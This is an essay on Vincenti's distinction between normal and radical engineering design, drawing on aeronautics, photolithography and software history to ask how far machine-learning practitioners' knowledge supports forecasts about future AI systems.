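# Normal and radical design: what engineering knowledge can say about future AI systems

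## Engineering knowledge and the question it raises about AI forecasts

Historians of technology distinguish two kinds of engineering design. In normal design, engineers improve a device whose workings and general layout they already know, as a car maker does with next year's model. In radical design, they don't yet know how to arrange the device, and sometimes not even how it will work. The distinction comes mostly from the history of aircraft and their engines, but it also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Practitioners, the people who work on designing, training or testing machine-learning systems, know a great deal about building today's models. Governments, journalists and survey researchers therefore ask them what AI will be able to do in ten or thirty years, and how dangerous it will be. By then, AI systems may have a very different design, which raises the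 question of whether knowing the present design qualifies anyone to forecast the future one.

How much engineers can say about future AI systems depends on what they know and how widely that knowledge applies. If engineering knowledge is essentially applied science, it should apply wherever the science does. The laws of mechanics, for example, hold for a three-wheeled car as well as for a four-wheeled one. If much of it is knowledge of particular devices, gained by building and testing them, how well it applies to other devices is an open question. Historians and philosophers began debating these two descriptions in the 1960s, without AI in mind.

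### Is engineering applied science?

For much of the twentieth century, the common view was that scientists make discoveries and engineers apply them. The motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair was "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". According to the National Academies Press's *Engineering in an Increasingly Complex Society*, the slogan was by then at least a generation out of date, because engineers in the chemical and electrical industries had long run their own research programmes. *A Neglected Topic* says the view nevertheless dominated science and technology policy for decades after the Second World War, and was one reason philosophers paid engineering so little attention. If technology only applies natural science, it contains no separate body of knowledge for them to study.

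The philosopher Mario Bunge's *Technology as Applied Science* (1966) became the classic statement of this position, though he held it in a mild form. He was partly attacking a cruder mistake, the belief that technology is a craft with no theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* explains, he divided technological theories into two types. Substantive theories concern the thing acted upon, such as airflow over a wing, and are largely applications of scientific theories. Operative theories concern the action itself, such as how best to share out a fleet of aircraft among routes. These grow out of applied research and take only methods from science, such as idealised models and correction by data. So even on Bunge's account, some of what engineers know does not come from science.

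Edwin Layton, an American historian of technology, went further and rejected the applied-science view, which treated science and engineering as two jobs within one community. *Edwin T. Layton, Jr*, a memorial essay from the Society for the History of Technology, traces his case through two articles. In the first, from 1971, Layton argued that by 1900 American engineers had formed a professional community much like that of the scientists, but with its own goals and values. In the second, "Technology as Knowledge" (1974), he described engineering as its own system of knowledge, centered on design and partly visual and non-verbal in its thinking. The existence of a separate community doesn't settle the question, since two professions can share one body of knowledge. Layton's later work on the hydraulic turbine is better evidence. He found that American and European millwrights had been developing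 their own design traditions and research methods since the eighteenth century.

Edward Constant's book *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) introduced the contrast between normal and radical technology. The book is about the jet engine, which displaced a piston engine whose designers understood it very well. Vincenti notes in *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy* (1992) that Constant derived "normal technology" from the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", which is research that solves puzzles within a framework the researchers accept.

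Walter Vincenti (1917–2019) turned these ideas into a general account of engineering knowledge. He worked as an engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American government body that preceded NASA, from 1940 to 1957, and then taught at Stanford. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) contains five case studies from American aeronautics between 1908 and 1953. One concerns the choice of wing sections, including a successful wing whose inventor had no sound theory of why it worked. Another describes how engineers turned pilots' opinions about an aeroplane's handling into measurable requirements. The others cover a way of calculating fluid flow that engineers needed and physics textbooks lacked, the riveting of smooth metal skins, and a long series of propeller tests. No adequate theory of propellers existed, so engineers changed the shape step by step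 and measured the performance.

He used this material to sort design knowledge into six kinds. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025), still call his scheme the best known and most influential of its type, but argue that it has no proper place for methods, the explicit procedures that engineers teach one another.

Vincenti deliberately focused on design and left out most of production and operation. He chose normal design, and mostly small problems low in an aircraft's design hierarchy, because he thought historians had neglected them. This choice limits the book's use in thinking about forecasts. Its five cases can show how knowledge grows while a design stays much the same, but not how much of that knowledge survives when the design changes. That question requires other cases, such as Constant's study of the jet engine.

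Vincenti also borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) separated knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Ryle denied that knowing how is just a matter of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs his best-known argument. If doing anything intelligently required first considering a proposition, then nobody could ever act, because considering a proposition can also be done well or badly and so would require considering another proposition first, and so on without end. Another, simpler argument is that a swimming teacher can point to a swimmer and truly say "that is a way you could swim", and the pupil can believe it and still sink. Philosophers on the other side reply that people often use facts without contemplating them, and that the swimmer knows the same fact as the pupil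 but in a practical way that the pupil lacks. Critics find this "practical way" obscure. Pitt (2001), in *What Engineers Know*, reports that Vincenti linked technology with knowing how and science with knowing that. This dispute doesn't have to be settled to see the problem for forecasting, which is that a person may be very good at training models without knowing any fact that implies a claim about what will happen.

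### What machine-learning practitioners build

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of them. Training automatically adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are good. The usual measure of how good they are is the loss, a number that falls as the outputs get closer to the desired ones.

Take a language model, which predicts the next word (strictly, the next word or fragment) of a text. Its loss is normally the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.11. Training consists of one small step repeated a huge number of times. The computer calculates the loss on a sample of text, works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter,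 and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. Computation, or "compute", is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For today's language models, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text.

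Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed result. The weights make up most of the model's parameters. Practitioners choose a network's architecture, the plan of its units and connections, before training starts. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, as an automated search for a function that approximates whatever process generated the data. The practitioner bets that the chosen architecture can represent a good enough function. This bet is reasonable because mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate almost any function, though the proofs don't guarantee that training will find the right one.

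The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind most of today's large language models. It updates its internal representation of each word in a passage by mixing in information from other words, in proportions that it calculates afresh for every passage.

Many models are also trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. Nobody has to write out the right answer beforehand. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the result of each before choosing the next. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is acting as an agent.

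*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) contrasts this approach with conventional engineering, in which designers use knowledge of the field and a precise model of the problem to tailor a solution. In machine learning, they specify an objective, a type of model and an optimisation technique, and training on large amounts of data determines the rest. Practitioners thus design the architecture and the training process directly, but the finished system only indirectly. The comparison with aircraft is loose here, since aircraft engineers don't set up a process that produces a wing and then examine the wing to find out how it works.

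Other writers have used Vincenti's ideas outside aeronautics. Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, applied them to software. He compared the small, well-understood problems that his own approach handles to those that older branches of engineering solve by normal design. He thought that too little specialisation among developers had held back normal design elsewhere in software. Almost nobody seems to have published anything similar about machine learning, so the application here is new and critics have not yet examined it.

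### The argument against practitioners' forecasts

The case for discounting what practitioners expect of the distant future has four steps.

1. Practitioners gained most of their knowledge by normal design.
2. Knowledge gained by normal design holds only for the configuration on which engineers gained it.
3. The AI systems that matter for long-run forecasts will be radically different from today's.
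4. So practitioners' knowledge is poor evidence about those systems.

If the argument is sound, it applies to hopeful and fearful forecasts alike. A practitioner who expects catastrophe and one who expects a useful but unremarkable technology would both be going beyond what their work has taught them.

Whether practitioners learned mainly by normal design is a historical question, and the answer may vary from person to person. Some were working when the transformer arrived and had to abandon an older design. Engineers also know things that don't come from the device they work on. The National Academies Press volume recounts Constant's point that engineers' knowledge runs from the most abstract science to the most local experience, and illustrates it with the geometry of Italian fortress builders and the craft of the stonecutters who built the walls. Machine learning practitioners know probability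 theory and the mathematics of optimisation, neither of which depends on the transformer. If, as one might object, machine learning is too young to have a settled design at all, the first step of the argument fails, but this would hardly help the forecasters, who would then lack the reliable knowledge that normal design brings, even about present systems.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that such knowledge holds only for its own configuration, which is probably too strong as stated. Pitt holds nearly the opposite view. He points out that engineers record their solutions in reference works and that other engineers use those solutions across fields. A good handbook of stress calculations can be used anywhere if the user allows for the circumstances, and the fundamentals of dam building do not change from one river to the next. In his view, scientific knowledge transfers less well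 because it depends on theories that scientists may later replace.

Pitt's examples show that some engineering knowledge carries over from one project to another. But stress calculations carry over because they concern materials, which behave the same way whatever one builds from them, and because a new dam is usually similar to earlier dams. In his proviso about circumstances, Pitt also assumes that the engineer knows which circumstances matter, and with a radically new device, often nobody knows this yet. It would be more defensible to claim that knowledge becomes less reliable as a design moves away from the one that produced it, and that some kinds of knowledge lose reliability faster than others. How far the conclusion holds would then depend on which kinds practitioners have.

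The claim that the important AI systems will be radically different is itself a forecast. Anyone who uses it to dismiss practitioners' forecasts should explain how they know it, and they cannot simply appeal to the practitioners. The claim may also be true of one part of a system and false of another, since a new overall arrangement can contain familiar components. It is much less plausible over two or three years than over thirty.

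Someone who accepts the first three steps can still doubt the last, because forecasts do not have to rest on knowledge of a design. A practitioner who predicts when machines will be able to do a certain job may be relying on the falling cost of computation, or on how often the field has replaced its own methods before. The argument is stronger against predictions of how an unfamiliar system will behave, or whether present safety techniques will work on it, because these depend much more on knowing how the system works. The argument also does not establish whom to ask instead, since practitioners could be poor guides to radically different systems and still be better than anyone else.

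## What makes a design normal or radical

Vincenti defined normal and radical design in terms of a device's operational principle and its normal configuration. He took the idea of an operational principle from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who later turned to philosophy.

### Operational principles

An operational principle is the way a device's parts work together to achieve its purpose. Polanyi set out the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In a passage quoted in *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026), he says that each part of a machine has a function, and that there is a reason why the part is there and connects to the others as it does. The operational principle is the whole chain of these reasons.

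Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, works through the example of a pendulum clock:

1. Gravity pulls on a hanging weight, and the weight turns a barrel.
2. A train of gears passes this turning force on to the hands and to a toothed wheel, the escapement wheel.
3. The escapement wheel advances by one tooth for each swing of the pendulum, so the hands turn in proportion to the number of swings.
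4. The pendulum swings at an almost constant rate, so the position of the hands shows how much time has passed since somebody set them.

Physics explains a good deal of this. For small swings, the time T that a pendulum takes to swing there and back is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. Steel grows longer by about 0.012% when it warms by 10°C. A steel pendulum then takes about 0.006% longer over each swing, and the clock loses roughly five seconds a day. Early pendulum clocks did run slow in summer and fast in winter, until clockmakers devised a pendulum that compensates for temperature. But nothing in the formula makes slow running a fault. It is a fault because people want the clock to keep time.

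Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that physics and chemistry alone cannot tell us that an object is a machine. He reasoned that a particular machine consists of certain materials in certain shapes, joined in a certain way, while the laws of physics and chemistry hold equally for every other shape and arrangement. The laws therefore cannot account for this arrangement or identify it as a machine. This step proves less than he wanted, because the laws don't fix the shape of a pebble either, and a pebble isn't a machine. His argument about purpose is stronger. A clock, unlike a pebble, can succeed or fail, and success and failure are not concepts of physics. Polanyi accepted that physics can establish the conditions in which a machine will work and explain why it broke down, but we have to know what the machine is for before asking those questions.

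One operational principle covers many different objects. Steam engines vary in size and material, but a single patent can cover them all if it describes the principle they share. People can therefore know a principle long before anyone knows how to build a device that uses it. In 1809 the English inventor George Cayley stated the principle of the fixed-wing aeroplane, which is that power drives a surface against the air and the air's resistance holds up the weight (Jackson, citing Vincenti). The Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane in 1903.

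### Normal configurations and the two kinds of design

A normal configuration is the general shape and arrangement that practitioners agree best embodies an operational principle. Vincenti gives the example of car designers, who usually assume, without much thought, that a car will have four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front. Cars with three wheels or rear engines work on the same principle, and some have sold well, but their designers had to choose those features deliberately.

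Before the jet, designers of aircraft engines took even more for granted. They assumed that the engine would burn petrol and drive pistons in a four-stroke cycle, and they didn't reconsider the type of valve. In powerful engines, they put air-cooled cylinders in a circle and liquid-cooled ones in rows. Their task was to make the engine lighter, more powerful or more economical, which was often very hard.

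In normal design, as Vincenti defines it, the engineer knows at the outset how the device works and what its customary features are, and can expect that a device properly designed along those lines will do its job. In radical design, the engineer largely lacks this knowledge, has never seen such a device before, and has "no presumption of success". The device only has to work well enough to be worth developing further.

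Karl Benz's first car, patented in 1886, met that standard. It had a single front wheel, steered with a crank handle, and was unstable on all but the smoothest surfaces. Benz probably chose one front wheel because he couldn't work out how to steer two. In a turn, the inner wheel has to point further inward than the outer one, and he didn't know of a mechanism that would do this, although a carriage builder had patented one about seventy years earlier. Jackson, who tells this story, adds that no design is radical in every respect. Benz, for instance, already had experience with petrol engines. Cars were an international industry by about 1905, but Jackson thinks car design didn't become normal until the 1920s.

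As the steering mechanism shows, Vincenti's definitions depend on what somebody knows, so the same problem can be radical for one person and normal for another. To judge how far practitioners' knowledge reaches, it makes more sense to ask what people in their field knew than what one inventor knew.

### Where the parallel with science breaks down

Constant described normal technology, which he modelled on Kuhn's normal science, as improving "the accepted tradition" or applying it under new or more stringent conditions. Vincenti adopted this description and specified what engineers accept, namely an operational principle and a normal configuration.

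The parallel with Kuhn fits everyday design work well. Engine designers in the 1930s improved their pistons and took for granted that an engine should have them.

The comparison with Kuhn works much less well for revolutions. In his account, scientists who adopt a new framework give up the old one, and the two may be incommensurable, leaving scientists no neutral standard for comparing them. Pitt uses this to contrast science with engineering. When scientists replace a flawed theory, they find that some of what they thought they knew was never true. The piston engine, however, worked as well after the jet arrived as before, and airlines could compare the two in speed and fuel use. Many manufacturers went on improving piston-engined airliners after the Second World War, as Spinardi and Slayton (2015) recount in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*. Kuhn's scientists also mostly wait for trouble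 before they change frameworks, while engineers sometimes abandon a design that still works because science suggests that it will fail later or that another will do much better. Constant called this situation a presumptive anomaly.

Engineers can change some parts of a device and keep others, so how much of their knowledge still applies depends on which parts they changed. If a new design were instead like a new Kuhnian framework, knowledge of the old device might lose its value all at once.

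### Levels of a design

Vincenti divided the design of an aeroplane into five levels, which Pitt quotes:

1. **Project definition.** Engineers turn a military or commercial need, usually a vague one, into a definite technical problem.
2. **Overall design.** They choose the arrangement and proportions of the whole aeroplane.
3. **Major components.** They divide the work into the wing, the fuselage, the landing gear, the electrical system and so on.
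4. **Disciplines.** They split each component according to the expertise it needs. The wing, for example, becomes an aerodynamic, a structural and a mechanical problem.
5. **Specific problems.** They divide these further. The aerodynamic design of a wing includes its outline, its cross-section and the flaps that give extra lift at low speed.

Designers sometimes have to move back up the list. If the wing turns out too heavy, for example, they may have to change the overall layout and then revise other components to match.

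One project can be radical at one level and normal at another. The British manufacturer Handley Page proposed an airliner that was all wing, with the passengers sitting inside it. The overall design was radical, but its designers could still have used ordinary landing gear. Flush riveting was the opposite case, with all the novelty at the lowest level and hardly any in the aeroplane's overall layout. Rivets with domed heads slowed aeroplanes down, so manufacturers wanted heads that lay level with the metal skin. The skin was often no more than a millimetre thick, and several companies worked from 1930 to 1950 to learn how to sink the heads into it without weakening it.

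Vincenti drew up these levels for normal design. In radical design, engineers may not yet know which components the design will have. A company can set up separate wing and fuselage teams only if it already knows that its aeroplane will have a wing and a fuselage. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) describe how early car makers tried petrol, electric and steam engines, steering wheels and tillers, and wooden and metal bodies. They had not yet agreed on what the main parts of a car were or how to put them together.

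### Three hard cases

The jet engine was radical when engineers first put it into an otherwise familiar aeroplane, because it worked on a different principle from the piston engine and propeller. The aeroplane as a whole still worked on Cayley's principle, but the new engine also changed its overall design. Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, had swept wings where the older propeller airliners had straight ones. Established aircraft makers understood that they had to learn about jets, but according to Henderson and Clark they missed how much the new engine would change how the engine and the rest of the plane interacted. This helped Boeing to overtake them.

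Later engines are harder to classify. An engine pushes an aeroplane forward by throwing air backward. Roughly, the push depends on the air's momentum, *mv* (its mass times its speed), while the energy needed is ½*mv*², so throwing twice the mass at half the speed gives the same push for half the energy. In a turbofan, the jet drives a fan that moves a larger mass of air more slowly. A turboprop does the same with a propeller. Spinardi and Slayton regard both as incremental steps from the original turbojet, at least from an engineer's point of view. But they also argue that engineers, airlines and business analysts may disagree about what is radical, and that scholars should study how each group uses the word instead of fixing its meaning in advance. This approach helps explain why airlines did or did not buy an engine, but it's less useful for deciding whether test results from one engine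 hold for another, because that depends on how the engines work.

A large change in size can also make a design hard to classify. Suppose engineers make a proven structure three times as large in every dimension. They know its principle and its arrangement, which should make this normal design. But its weight increases 27-fold and the cross-section of its supports only ninefold, so the stress in the supports triples. The engineers' confidence came from structures of the usual size, and it may not be justified at the new size. Some long bridges have collapsed because their builders relied on experience with shorter ones.

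Changes in other dimensions can have similar effects. In the 1970s car makers began using a stronger steel, which allowed thinner body panels. Henderson and Clark describe one company whose engineers used their traditional methods to design an engine hood from this steel. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody knew quite why. Vincenti's definition requires a reasonable expectation of success as well as a known design, and engineers lack that expectation in cases like these. It seems best to call such a design normal within the range that engineers have tested, and to leave the question open beyond it.

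The last case is a new system made of familiar devices. Vincenti called a device a single, fairly compact thing and a system a set of devices with a collective purpose. Jackson makes the stronger claim that normal design applies only to devices and that a system without close precedents always needs radical design. Even if engineers know every part, the combination may be new, and so may the ways the parts interfere with each other. Telephone companies had this problem in the late twentieth century, when features such as call forwarding and call barring interacted in surprising and sometimes harmful ways. Jackson also gives the example of a lift, where one part of the control software sends the lift to people who call it and another locks it in place when there is a fault. Both parts may be familiar, but somebody still has to decide which takes precedence.

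Jackson is right about new combinations, but the difference between devices and systems, which he himself says is relative, doesn't add much. A landing gear is a system of struts and other parts, and also a device within an aeroplane, which is a device within an airline. Airliners are systems by almost any standard, yet their makers have for decades designed them by cautiously changing earlier ones. A design is radical when it lacks a close precedent, and this can happen at any level.

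### Why software has so little normal design

Jackson used these ideas to explain why software fails so often. In 1968 NATO sponsored a conference on "software engineering", a deliberately provocative name for something that hardly existed yet. The organisers hoped programmers would adopt the theoretical foundations and practical habits of established engineers. According to Jackson, the participants never looked closely at those engineers and so missed their most obvious trait, specialisation. Civil engineers, for example, don't design cars. A community that spends decades on one kind of product builds up a stock of normal designs, which Jackson thinks makes its products dependable. Software has such communities for file systems, databases and compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Jackson doubted it had them for most systems that control things in the physical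 world.

He gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software defects caused massive radiation overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The researchers who investigated could use standard names for the machine's physical parts, such as the turntable and the flattener, but the parts of the software had no standard names. They identified specific errors, but their recommendations mostly concerned general matters such as documentation and testing. They couldn't recommend a better arrangement for the software of a radiotherapy machine, because there was no normal design to refer to. About 25 years later, newer machines were involved in a larger number of very similar incidents.

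Jackson also blames researchers who became so successful at proving small programs correct that many lost interest in whether people could understand a program's structure. His diagnosis is plausible, but his examples can't establish it. Most of the specialised software that works well is used by its own makers and has little contact with the physical world. He mentions both facts, and either could explain much of the software's quality even if specialisation mattered less than he thinks.

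### How familiar parts can hide a new design

Henderson and Clark wanted to explain why experienced companies sometimes lose to newcomers after a change in their product that looks minor. They separated knowledge of components from what they called architectural knowledge, which concerns how the components fit and work together. ("Architecture" here means the layout of any product, not only of a neural network.) This gave them four kinds of change:

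| Kind of change | Ideas behind the components | Links between components | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Same | Same | A ceiling fan gets better blades |
| Modular | New | Same | A digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
| Architectural | Same | New | A maker of ceiling fans brings out a portable fan |
| Radical | New | New | Central air conditioning replaces fans |

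They treat these as matters of degree. Their "radical" is also narrower than Vincenti's. He counts a design as radical if engineers largely don't know how to arrange its components, even when they know all of them, so an architectural change can be radical in his sense.

Henderson and Clark tested their idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. An aligner positions a patterned mask over a wafer with a light-sensitive coating and shines light through the mask. In a two-year field study, they collected the costs and sales of every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer of each project where they could, and sent the resulting company histories to the interviewees for correction.

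The basic ideas behind the light source, focusing device, alignment system and mechanical holder stayed the same. But the way the parts had to work together changed four times, and each time a different company took the lead. The percentages below are shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986, when the second type of stepper was still new.

| Generation | How it printed the pattern | Leading firm | Share of a firm prominent in the previous generation |
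|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Mask touched the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Mask sat just above the wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors scanned an image of the mask onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projected the image onto one area after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Larger lenses, with a separate alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

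The established firms had usually invested heavily in the next generation. Kasper Instruments, for instance, supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. That year it became the first to offer a contact aligner that could also work as a proximity aligner, holding the mask slightly above the wafer to reduce damage to both. The mechanism that sets this gap matters very little in a contact aligner, because the mask rests on the wafer while the light is on. But in a proximity aligner it has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer and at the right distance, both exactly, and its accuracy depends as much on how it fits with the other components as on its own design.

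Kasper's engineers made only slight changes to the old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the company mostly blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. A team that examined Canon's rival machine judged it by the standards for contact aligners and declared it "merely a copy", overlooking the redesigned gap mechanism that made it better. Customers rarely used Kasper's aligners with the gap, and the company left the industry in 1981.

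Perkin-Elmer's mistake is even more relevant to forecasting. Its engineers compared their scanners with the new steppers and correctly predicted how the individual components of both would progress, but they didn't foresee that better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give the steppers a decisive advantage. GCA, which took the lead from Perkin-Elmer, later dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy too. GCA had organised its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for understanding how the components worked together.

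Henderson and Clark argue that people stop discussing a layout once they all accept it. Their knowledge of it turns into habits about whom to talk to, which information to ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save time as long as the layout lasts. After it changes, the designers of a fan's motor and blades still talk to each other, but their habits may lead them to discuss the wrong things.

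This case calls for caution, since Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for, and they classified the changes after they knew which firms had lost. Kasper also had trouble with large-scale manufacturing and went through several changes of top management. A company's failure doesn't show that its engineers misunderstood the new design. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with such radios, using technology licensed from RCA.

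Still, Henderson and Clark found similar failures of recognition in all four changes, and these reveal a gap in Vincenti's definition. He describes normal designers as people who know how their device works. Kasper's engineers believed they knew, and they treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of their product line. Engineers can evidently do partly radical design without noticing, so a design feeling familiar to them is weak evidence that it is normal.

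### A test for new designs

To classify a new design, one can ask what changed, at which level, and whether the operational principle changed or only the arrangement. If only the size or the operating conditions changed, one can also ask how far the design goes beyond what engineers have tested. If all the parts are familiar, one should check whether any of them now depends on another in a new way, as the gap mechanism did in the proximity aligner.

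Whether a design uses a new principle depends on whether we look at a component or the whole device. A temperature-compensated pendulum improves one component and can leave the rest of the clock unchanged. In a quartz clock, a vibrating crystal replaces the pendulum. This is a completely new principle for the part that keeps the beat, and experience with pendulums is of little use in designing it. The principle of the whole clock is much the same, since it still counts regular beats and displays the total. A pendulum maker and a clock-face maker could therefore disagree about whether the quartz clock was radical, and each would be right about their own part.

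## The six kinds of knowledge that engineers use

A clockmaker who changes from pendulums to quartz crystals no longer needs the formula for a pendulum's swing. She still needs to know how accurate her customers want the clock to be, how to cut gears for the hands and how to find a fault. A change of design affects some kinds of knowledge much more than others. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti listed six kinds: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and design instrumentalities. *What Structural Engineers Know* (Schmidt, 2008) points out that Vincenti accepted that these overlap and that there may be others.

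### Fundamental design concepts

The fundamental design concepts are a device's operational principle and its normal configuration. Engineers usually bring both to a task without stating them. The Davis wing shows how much engineers can do with these concepts even when they can't explain why a design works.

In the 1930s most American designers chose a wing's cross-section from a catalogue of 78 that the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) had tested, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. David Davis, an inventor working alone, offered the Consolidated Aircraft Corporation a section that looked unlike any of them. In September 1937 the company agreed to pay for a wind-tunnel test. The results were so good that people suspected a fluke or a calibration error. The following August, engineers tested the wing in a new tunnel alongside a conventional wing of similar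 size, and it again did better. Consolidated used it on the B-24, which became the most numerous bomber of the Second World War.

The engineers could judge the wing without understanding it because they knew what a wing was for and how this one would fit into an otherwise familiar aeroplane. The explanation came a few years later. According to the student aerospace association EUROAVIA Forlì-Bologna, Davis had hit on a shape that kept the air near the surface flowing smoothly for longer, which reduced friction. But this only works if the surface is very smooth. The wind-tunnel models were smooth enough, but the factory-built wings were rougher and seem to have lost most of the benefit. Nobody had a reason to expect this, because the wing's success in the tunnel was still unexplained.

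### Criteria and specifications

Engineers have to translate the general purpose of a device into specific, measurable requirements. Vincenti's example is the handling of aeroplanes. By about 1918 pilots were asking for aeroplanes that were, in Jackson's words, "stable, responsive, unsurprising and satisfactory to fly", but a designer can't calculate whether an aeroplane will be unsurprising.

In the 1930s Edward Warner, a consultant to the Douglas company on its DC-4 airliner, wrote the first American set of requirements for flying qualities. At Warner's request, the NACA engineer Hartley Soulé tested an existing aeroplane against them and found that several needed revision. Nobody yet had enough data to write reliable requirements. Gilruth explains in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* that researchers needed to flight-test many aeroplanes so that they could compare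 the measurements with pilots' opinions.

To do this, they first had to decide what to measure. They suspected that pilots' opinions depended mainly on how far and how hard the pilots had to move the controls, both in normal flight and in manoeuvres. Then they had to develop instruments and test procedures to measure these things, and pilots had to become clearer about what they liked. Researchers could set limits that separated the aeroplanes pilots found satisfactory from the rest only after this work was done. Gilruth based his original requirements on 16 aeroplanes, according to the NASA monograph *Journey in Aeronautical Research*. The process took about 25 years, from the pilots' first complaints to usable specifications.

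Engineers can also forget that they ever had to learn a criterion. In *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* (Invention & Technology), Vincenti recalls his professors telling him categorically in the late 1930s that a properly designed aeroplane should return to steady flight by itself after a gust, even if the pilot has let go of the stick. They took this for granted, although the first aeroplanes the Wright brothers flew were unstable.

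### Theoretical tools

Theoretical tools are the mathematics and concepts that engineers use to do calculations and think about designs. Some are pure mathematics or established physics. Others apply to only one type of device, and some rest on assumptions that engineers know to be false but find useful.

Vincenti's main example is control-volume analysis. Gray (2008), in *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem*, defines a control volume as any region of space that the analyst imagines separated from everything else. The engineer then does a kind of bookkeeping on its contents:

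rate of increase inside = rate of creation inside + net rate of flow in

The quantity can be mass, energy, momentum or something else. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used the idea, without spelling it out, to analyse a jet of water hitting a flat plate. Suppose the jet moves at 10 metres per second and has a cross-section of 10 square centimetres. Then 10 kilograms of water arrive every second, carrying 100 units of momentum towards the plate. The water leaves sideways, so it carries none of this away. To stop the water's forward motion, the plate must push back with a force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. In general, the force is

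F = ρAv²

where ρ is the density of the water, A is the jet's cross-section and v is its speed. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the complicated swirling where the water hits the plate. Similar bookkeeping gives the thrust of a jet engine from the air and fuel that go in and the exhaust that comes out.

The force calculation uses no physics newer than Newton's laws, but until about 1910 engineers and mathematicians used the method only occasionally, for particular problems. The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl and his students then began to apply it systematically, and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put it into a general form between 1945 and about 1955. Engineers had to develop the method themselves because physicists usually followed a fixed piece of matter and had less use for one suited to machines with fluid constantly running through them.

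Engineers also have to find out whether a theory is good enough to design with. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes tests he directed between 1946 and 1948 on wings at supersonic speeds. Allen Puckett of Caltech had calculated that a triangular wing would have much less drag if its thickest part was near the front. His theory covered drag from air pressure but not from friction. Vincenti's team built one wing that was thickest 20% of the way back and another that was thickest at 50%. The first wing had more drag than the second.

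To find out why, they coated both wings with a liquid made mainly of glycerin, which dries faster where the airflow is turbulent. After running the tunnel, they dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck wherever the surface was still wet. The air had flowed smoothly over about three quarters of one wing but only a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge. Turbulent air causes more friction, so the shape that reduced the pressure drag had increased the friction drag by a larger amount. Everyone knew that the theory left out friction, but they hadn't known that the shape Puckett recommended would increase it so much.

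### Quantitative data

Designers need numbers that describe how things are, such as the strength of an alloy, and numbers that prescribe how things should be, such as the margin of safety in a structure. When engineers can't calculate the numbers from theory, they can often get them by parameter variation, which means changing a device's dimensions or conditions step by step and measuring its performance each time.

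William Durand and Everett Lesley did this with propellers at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. Propellers are harder to analyse than wings because the blades turn as they move forward, so the tip moves through the air much faster than the part near the hub. Durand and Lesley tested about 150 designs in a wind tunnel. They varied the shape of the blades, the airspeed and the speed of rotation (*The Durand Lesley Propeller Collection*, a 2015 blog post).

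The usual measure of a propeller's performance is its efficiency, the share of the engine's power that goes into moving the aeroplane:

η = TV/P

Here T is the thrust, V is the speed of flight and P is the engine power. For a given shape, efficiency depends mainly on the ratio

J = V/(nD)

where n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. Take a 3-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 60 feet per second. Its J is 60/(30 × 3), or 0.67. A 9-foot propeller turning 20 times a second at 120 feet per second has the same J, so it should have about the same efficiency. A designer who knew the planned speed of the aeroplane and its engine could work out J, look up how different blades had performed at that value, and choose one.

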